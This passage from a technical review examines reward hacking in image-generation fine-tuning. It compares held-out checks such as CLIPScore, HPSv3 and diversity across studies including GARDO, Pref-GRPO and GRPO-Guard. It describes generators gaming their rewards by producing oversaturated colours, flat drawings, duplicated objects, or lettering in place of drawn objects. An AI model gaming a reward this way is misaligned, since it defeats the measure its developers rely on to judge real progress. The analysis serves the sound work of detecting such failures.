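| SDXL, PickScore | 31.17 | 33.34 | 60.8% |

ImageReFL had a higher CLIPScore than ReFL and won more votes in all four cases. ReFL had the higher reward each time, so using CLIPScore corrected the ranking that reward alone would have given. The vote was closest in the case with the smallest CLIPScore gap.

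The size of the gap was a less reliable guide to the vote. The largest gap, 2.17 points, came with 60.8% of the vote, while a gap of 1.63 points came with 70.7%. The study collected 4,800 votes across three questions, four settings and two rival methods. If it spread them evenly, each percentage is based on about 200 votes, so 51.8% is effectively a tie and the evidence for the preference in the second row is weak.

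Variety may also have influenced the voters. They saw whole rows of images and also answered a question about diversity, which ImageReFL won 68% to 77% of the time. A row of nearly identical pictures might seem a worse match for the text even if each picture is accurate.

Classifier-free guidance could also explain the higher CLIPScores. It strengthens the influence of the prompt, and the original model used it while the tuned model did not, so ImageReFL had guidance for 30 or 35 of its 40 steps. Guidance may account for as much of the gain in CLIPScore as reduced reward hacking does. CLIPScore still agrees with the voters, but this makes it harder to tell from the scores what optimising the reward did. The results also compare two tuned models without including the original, so they can't show whether CLIPScore would detect a decline from that starting point.

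### Choosing held-out metrics with different weaknesses

Some researchers use several preference scorers instead of CLIPScore. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* optimised HPSv2 and checked the results with PickScore and ImageReward. The researchers point out that this works only if the scorers fail in different ways.

Their results show that such checks can also contradict each other. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with AlignProp, another method that follows the reward's gradient, HPSv2.1 rose from 23.57 to 24.93 on the HPD prompts. PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, while ImageReward rose from −0.069 to 0.032. The conclusion of a researcher who used only one of these checks would have depended on which one they chose.

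The paper also proposes a warning sign that needs no second metric during training. It measures how much the reward drops when someone changes the image very slightly in the worst possible direction:

sharpness = average of [ r(x) − lowest r within a small distance of x ]

A reward gained from a real improvement in the image should survive a tiny change to the pixels, but one that depends on a fragile pattern may not. During fine-tuning, sharpness (the reward's sensitivity to such changes) correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so these held-out scores tended to be lower when the reward was more fragile.

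The researchers then trained with a version of the reward that discounts these fragile gains. With AlignProp, all three scores rose well above their earlier values. They also ran a study with 17 raters on SDXL and SD3, using two other fine-tuning methods. The raters preferred the new versions for their match to the text in 57% to 68% of comparisons. The researchers describe the study as too small for firm conclusions, but it checked adherence without relying on CLIP, because the raters were asked about the text separately.

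## Training runs tracked with several metrics at once

When one held-out score rises and another falls, a researcher has to decide which to believe. Several teams have logged many scores during the same training runs and also looked closely at the images, which helps show what each kind of score responds to. Most of these teams did not log CLIPScore, so much of the evidence about it in this section is indirect.

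### What each reward changed in Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise. They ran about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with each of four rewards:

- HPS, a preference scorer based on CLIP
- GDino, which uses the object detector Grounding DINO to look for the requested objects
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
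- HPS and GDino together

The team logged eight scores during training. HPS, PickScore, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA (a predictor of image quality) mostly reflect how good a picture looks. GDino, ORM and VQAScore measure the match to the prompt. UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model trained to rate images, covers both.

Each reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but lowered the content scores, and the run's metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on GDino or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise steadily in any run. The VQAScore result is the most interesting, because VQAScore, like GDino and ORM, is meant to measure prompt adherence. It should have risen if training on GDino or ORM had made the images match their prompts much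 better.

The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. The HPS model produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, while the GDino and ORM models produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Using HPS and GDino together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours still looked unnatural. All four runs produced distorted or duplicated objects. The larger Janus-Pro-7B showed similar trends.

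### Clean and faulty images for the same prompt

The test on 202 pairs of clean and faulty images measures how often existing scores detect these distortions. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half a correct answer, so random guessing would give 0.50.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
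| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Scores with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. GDino and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, so they mostly gave no information about the fault. The Aesthetic Score almost never tied, and it scored the faulty image higher more often than chance would explain. UnifiedReward tied on 92 pairs but scored the clean image higher in 86 of the other 110, so it is more useful than its accuracy suggests.

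Hong and colleagues left CLIPScore out of this test. The two CLIP-based scores give only indirect evidence about it, because HPS was further trained on human preferences and the Aesthetic Score doesn't use the prompt. Anyone with the images could test CLIPScore in a few seconds of computing.

ArtifactReward is the team's own addition. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and computes

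ArtifactReward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The team started with a simple question and had a program examine the model's mistakes, propose new wordings and keep those that best separated about 200 labelled images. They didn't retrain the model. One resulting instruction is to look for faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

The accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat optimistic, because the paper doesn't describe keeping the images used to tune the question separate from the 202 test pairs. ArtifactReward also doesn't use the prompt, so a flawless picture of a cow could score well when the prompt was for a horse. ArtifactReward can therefore supplement an adherence metric but not replace one.

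None of the four original training runs produced a meaningful rise in ArtifactReward. A GPT-4o judge, however, rated every trained 1B model above the original model for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. The HPS model's realism rating rose from 0.355 to 0.452, despite the distortions the team saw. On EvalAlign, another model-based test, the trained models' ratings for faithfulness to reality stayed within about 0.02 of the original model's 0.764. Adding ArtifactReward to the training raised them to between 0.88 and 0.93.

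The judge may have been right about the small model. Its images were poor to begin with, so training could have made them more realistic on average while adding new faults. With the stronger 7B model, Hong and colleagues found that HPS training lowered the judge's ratings from 0.547 to 0.475 for realism and from 0.434 to 0.416 for consistency.

### When the match improves and the picture gets worse

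An alignment score can rise as reward hacking gets worse. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with its own method and with Flow-GRPO, which uses the same group-based learning as DanceGRPO. One reward was the GenEval score, which relies on object detection. UnifiedReward then rated the images from 1 to 5 in three ways.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | Alignment | Coherence | Style |
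|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.85 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.89 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 |

The team describes the later version as severely hacked. Its images had lost most of their detail and become almost flat drawings, yet it had the highest alignment score of the three.

A typical GenEval prompt, "A photo of two trains", mentions no station, weather or light, so a flat drawing of two trains on an empty background can satisfy almost all of it. Training improved the few things that the prompts specified and removed things that they left open. The alignment score correctly rose with the improvement, but it couldn't measure the loss because the prompts didn't mention what was removed.

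The team wanted a single number that would stop rising when hacking began, so they defined

corrected score = r × (u − 3) + 0.2

where r is the reward and u is an average of UnifiedReward's ratings. For a second task, which rewarded legible text in the image, u includes all three ratings. For GenEval, they left out alignment because it rose with the degree of hacking.

Leaving the alignment score out of the average changes the ranking. With only coherence and style, the original model scores 0.465, the earlier Flow-GRPO version 0.476 and the later, severely hacked version 0.464. With alignment included, the scores are 0.438, 0.507 and 0.509, and the severely hacked version comes first. Excluding alignment was sensible, but the team decided to do so only after looking at the images. A researcher with only the numbers would have had no obvious reason to exclude it.

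On the text task, people also disagreed with the alignment score. Twenty-one participants chose the best match to each prompt from 20 sets of four images. They picked the original model 26.7% of the time and an early Flow-GRPO version 16.9%, although UnifiedReward had rated the Flow-GRPO version slightly higher for alignment (3.288 against 3.257). The voting rules may account for some of this, because participants could declare a tie among the trained models and votes could be split between two Flow-GRPO versions. But another plausible reason is visible in the images, where Flow-GRPO had enlarged the lettering until it crowded out the rest of the scene.

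CLIPScore should also be a weak check for prompts that only name an animal, since almost any recognisable picture of the animal matches. Scoring the generator on prompts more detailed than those used in training would be a harder test.

### What CLIPScore recorded in GARDO

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *GARDO* by recording CLIPScore while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on similar rewards. In the table, HPSv3 is a newer preference scorer built on a vision-language model. Diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt, measured with DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions.

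| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.58 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text reward | 0.52 | 0.93 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| GenEval reward | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval reward, penalty on all images | 0.81 | 0.64 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval reward, GARDO | 0.95 | 0.68 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

With the GenEval reward and no penalty, CLIPScore rose by 0.2 points while HPSv3 fell by almost 3 and diversity by more than a quarter. The example images have noise, blurred backgrounds and ripple-like artifacts. A researcher who checked only CLIPScore would have concluded that training did no harm. CLIPScore may still have measured prompt adherence correctly, since the model followed GenEval's prompts much better after training.

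In the run trained on the text reward, GenEval accuracy dropped by 11 percentage points, a serious loss of ability. CLIPScore also fell, but by only 0.3. Given the variation between prompts estimated earlier, reliably detecting a fall that small would take about 1,000 prompts.

He and colleagues also use several scores during training in an unusual way. They optimise only one reward and use two others to find images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image x, they compute

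U(x) = w(x) − average of w₁(x) and w₂(x)

where w is the share of the other images in the batch that x beats on the reward, and w₁ and w₂ are the same shares for the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on the reward but only 20% on the Aesthetic Score and 30% on ImageReward. Its U is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so its high reward probably comes from a flaw in the reward.

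GARDO then penalises drift from a reference model only for the images with the highest U, about 10% of them. It updates the reference model from time to time and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the others for the same prompt. In the table, a penalty on all images protected HPSv3 but limited GenEval to 0.81, while GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and kept HPSv3 close to its original level.

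The paper lists the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward among its unseen metrics, but GARDO uses both to help choose which images to penalise. Its good results on them are therefore weaker evidence than its results on CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv3, which it doesn't use for that choice. The calculation behind that choice could also be used after training to rank images by how far their reward exceeds their other scores, which could include CLIPScore. This would pick out individual failures that an average hides.

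### Preference scorers that rise together

Adding more metrics doesn't help much if they share a weakness. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward. The HPSv2 score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward instead, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

The table shows how other scores changed. UniGenBench is the team's own benchmark, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks one to five specific requirements for each of 600 prompts.

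| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |

After training on HPSv2, all three preference and beauty scores rose while all three adherence benchmarks fell. The team treats the preference and beauty scores as independent measures of quality because none of them was a training reward. But all three approximate human taste and can easily favour the same bright colours, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The paper doesn't report which training step these figures come from, so the scored images may not show the oversaturation at its worst.

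The category results from T2I-CompBench suggest that CLIPScore would also have been poor at detecting the HPSv2 model's losses. The model lost 6 points on 2D positions and 5.5 on object counts, both of which CLIPScore measures poorly. It gained slightly on colour and more on shape and texture. T2I-CompBench normally uses CLIPScore to score non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another, and in that category the model's result fell only from 30.67 to 30.20.

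The UniGenBench results depend on a model judge, Gemini. The team compared its judgements with those of five human annotators on 400 individual requirements, and it agreed with the majority 83% of the time. That agreement is high enough to support a drop that two other benchmarks confirm, but differences of a point or two could be judge error.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, combined three similar scores, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, into one. They divided each score by the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's value and averaged the results, so the original model scores 1.00. After Flow-GRPO training, the composite fell to 0.84 with the GenEval reward and 0.88 with a text reward. They computed it on PickScore's varied prompts instead of GenEval's short ones, which may have helped to reveal the damage.

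With PickScore as the reward, the composite rose to 1.16, but the trained model drew nearly identical faces from different random seeds and bodies with distorted proportions. The composite works for rewards that check rules, such as legible text, because those rewards don't measure beauty and a preference scorer can detect when it declines. It is much less useful when the reward is another preference scorer. Even a perfect rating of individual images would miss the identical faces, because they are noticeable only when several images are compared.

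GRPO-Guard traces part of the over-optimisation to the training method. Flow-GRPO is meant to limit how much more likely an update can make any one denoising choice, but a bias in the calculation meant the limit almost never applied to choices with above-average rewards. Correcting this raised the composite from 0.84 to 0.89 with the GenEval reward and from 0.88 to 0.99 with the text reward. The 0.89 is still well below the original model's 1.00, so flaws in the reward itself must also matter.

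### Small score gaps with large effects

*Pref-GRPO* offers another explanation for why reward hacking sets in so quickly. Flow-GRPO, like DanceGRPO, divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. This can magnify tiny gaps between scores, so training can push as hard on a meaningless difference as on a real one. For example, four similar images might have HPSv2 scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 would give the same advantages, although the gaps are 50 times as large.

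To fix this, the team uses a vision-language model to pick the better image in each pair, and an image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This raised UniGenBench to 69.46 and GenEval to 70.53, well above the other versions, without obvious oversaturation or darkening.

The argument about small gaps can't fully explain this success. If the comparisons put four images in a clear order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same four advantages as before. Win rates do limit the influence of one extreme score, and a model may judge two similar images more accurately side by side. To separate these effects, the team converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. That greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but UniGenBench rose only from 63.62 to 64.32, so most of the gain on that benchmark came from the pairwise judge.

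He et al. tested the effect of the division by removing it. With the GenEval reward, the HPSv3 score rose only from 6.73 to 6.91, still far below the original 9.70. The division may do more harm with HPSv2, whose scores lie closer together, but removing it doesn't fix a flawed reward.

### Numbers written instead of drawn

Checks that use language or object detection avoid some of CLIPScore's problems, but a generator can exploit them too. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced DDPO, describes an experiment that rewarded a generator when the vision-language model LLaVA's description of its image resembled the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image showed eight turtles beneath garbled lettering that resembled "six turtles".

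Writing in an image can mislead both LLaVA and CLIP. CLIP, for example, classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a paper label that said "iPod". A researcher who used CLIPScore to check a LLaVA-based reward might therefore see both scores rise because of lettering in the images. For prompts that ask for a number of turtles, an object detector would be a better check, because lettering doesn't look like a turtle. Detectors have their own weaknesses, as the flat drawings from GenEval training show.

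One response is to replace a single overall score with explicit rules. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what an overall score can hide. The prompt was for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3 added a person who was not in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

Their method has a vision-language model explain why people preferred one image to another and turn the explanations into general rules. A judge then estimates how likely each image is to satisfy each rule. The final score is

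score = Σ_j w_j × P(yes | rule j, prompt, image)

The program chooses the weights w_j so that the total predicts human choices. It drops rules that add little and writes new ones for the image pairs it still gets wrong. It needs only 256 pairs to learn from.

On MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences between images, CLIPScore agreed with people 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. PickScore reached 57.4% and HPSv3 59.4%, while the small judge Qwen3-VL-8B reached 62.5% with the rules. These preferences cover overall quality as well as prompt adherence, so CLIPScore's result doesn't measure adherence alone. The rules add less when the judge is strong. Gemini 3 Flash reached 70.8% when it compared two images without them and at most 71.4% with them.

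Kao and colleagues also used the rules as a training reward. On short prompts in UniGenBench++, a later version of UniGenBench, training on HPSv3 lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 61.0 to 58.8, while training on rules learned from HPSv3's data raised it to 62.7. On TIIF, another prompt-adherence benchmark, both rewards raised the score from 65.3, to 68.8 with HPSv3 and 71.6 with the rules. The HPSv3 results differ between the benchmarks partly because TIIF gives weight to written text, the category in which the HPSv3 model gained most.

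Explicit rules make a failure easier to trace, because a researcher can see which rule an image satisfied and look for the mistake. But the calculation still uses a vision-language model, so if lettering in an image can make the model wrongly detect six turtles, a rule about the number of objects may fail in the same way.

### Combining rewards and combining checks

Each reward has its own flaws, and training on several at once has mostly helped, but only to a limited extent. Adding GDino to HPS made Janus-Pro's training more stable but did not remove the distorted objects. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 brought FLUX.1-dev's adherence scores back to slightly above their original level, but some oversaturation remained. This would be expected if CLIPScore responds to missing content but is largely unaffected by unnatural colour.

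Using more rewards doesn't guarantee that they cover more kinds of flaw. T2I-R1, another method for training Janus-Pro, combines HPS, an object detector, a question-answering model and ORM, none of which was designed to penalise distortion. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, the GPT-4o judge's realism rating for the 1B model rose from 0.495 to 0.558.

Rewards can also conflict. When He and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% Aesthetic Score and 10% ImageReward, text accuracy improved much more slowly than with GARDO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes Multi-GRPO, which, like DanceGRPO, standardises each reward separately before combining them. This balances the rewards' influence but can't add a signal that none of them provides.

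Several metrics are a more useful check than one, provided that they measure different things. In GARDO's run with the GenEval reward, CLIPScore rose slightly, but HPSv3 showed a serious loss of quality and the diversity score showed that the images had become more alike. The results are easier to interpret separately than as an average, in which a gain on one metric can cancel a loss on another.

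Each additional metric raises the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher tests eight independent metrics and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant drop by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Real metrics overlap in what they measure, so the true figure is usually lower. Choosing the metrics before training, and deciding which failure each is supposed to detect, makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. If a metric later becomes part of the reward, a different one needs to replace it as a check.
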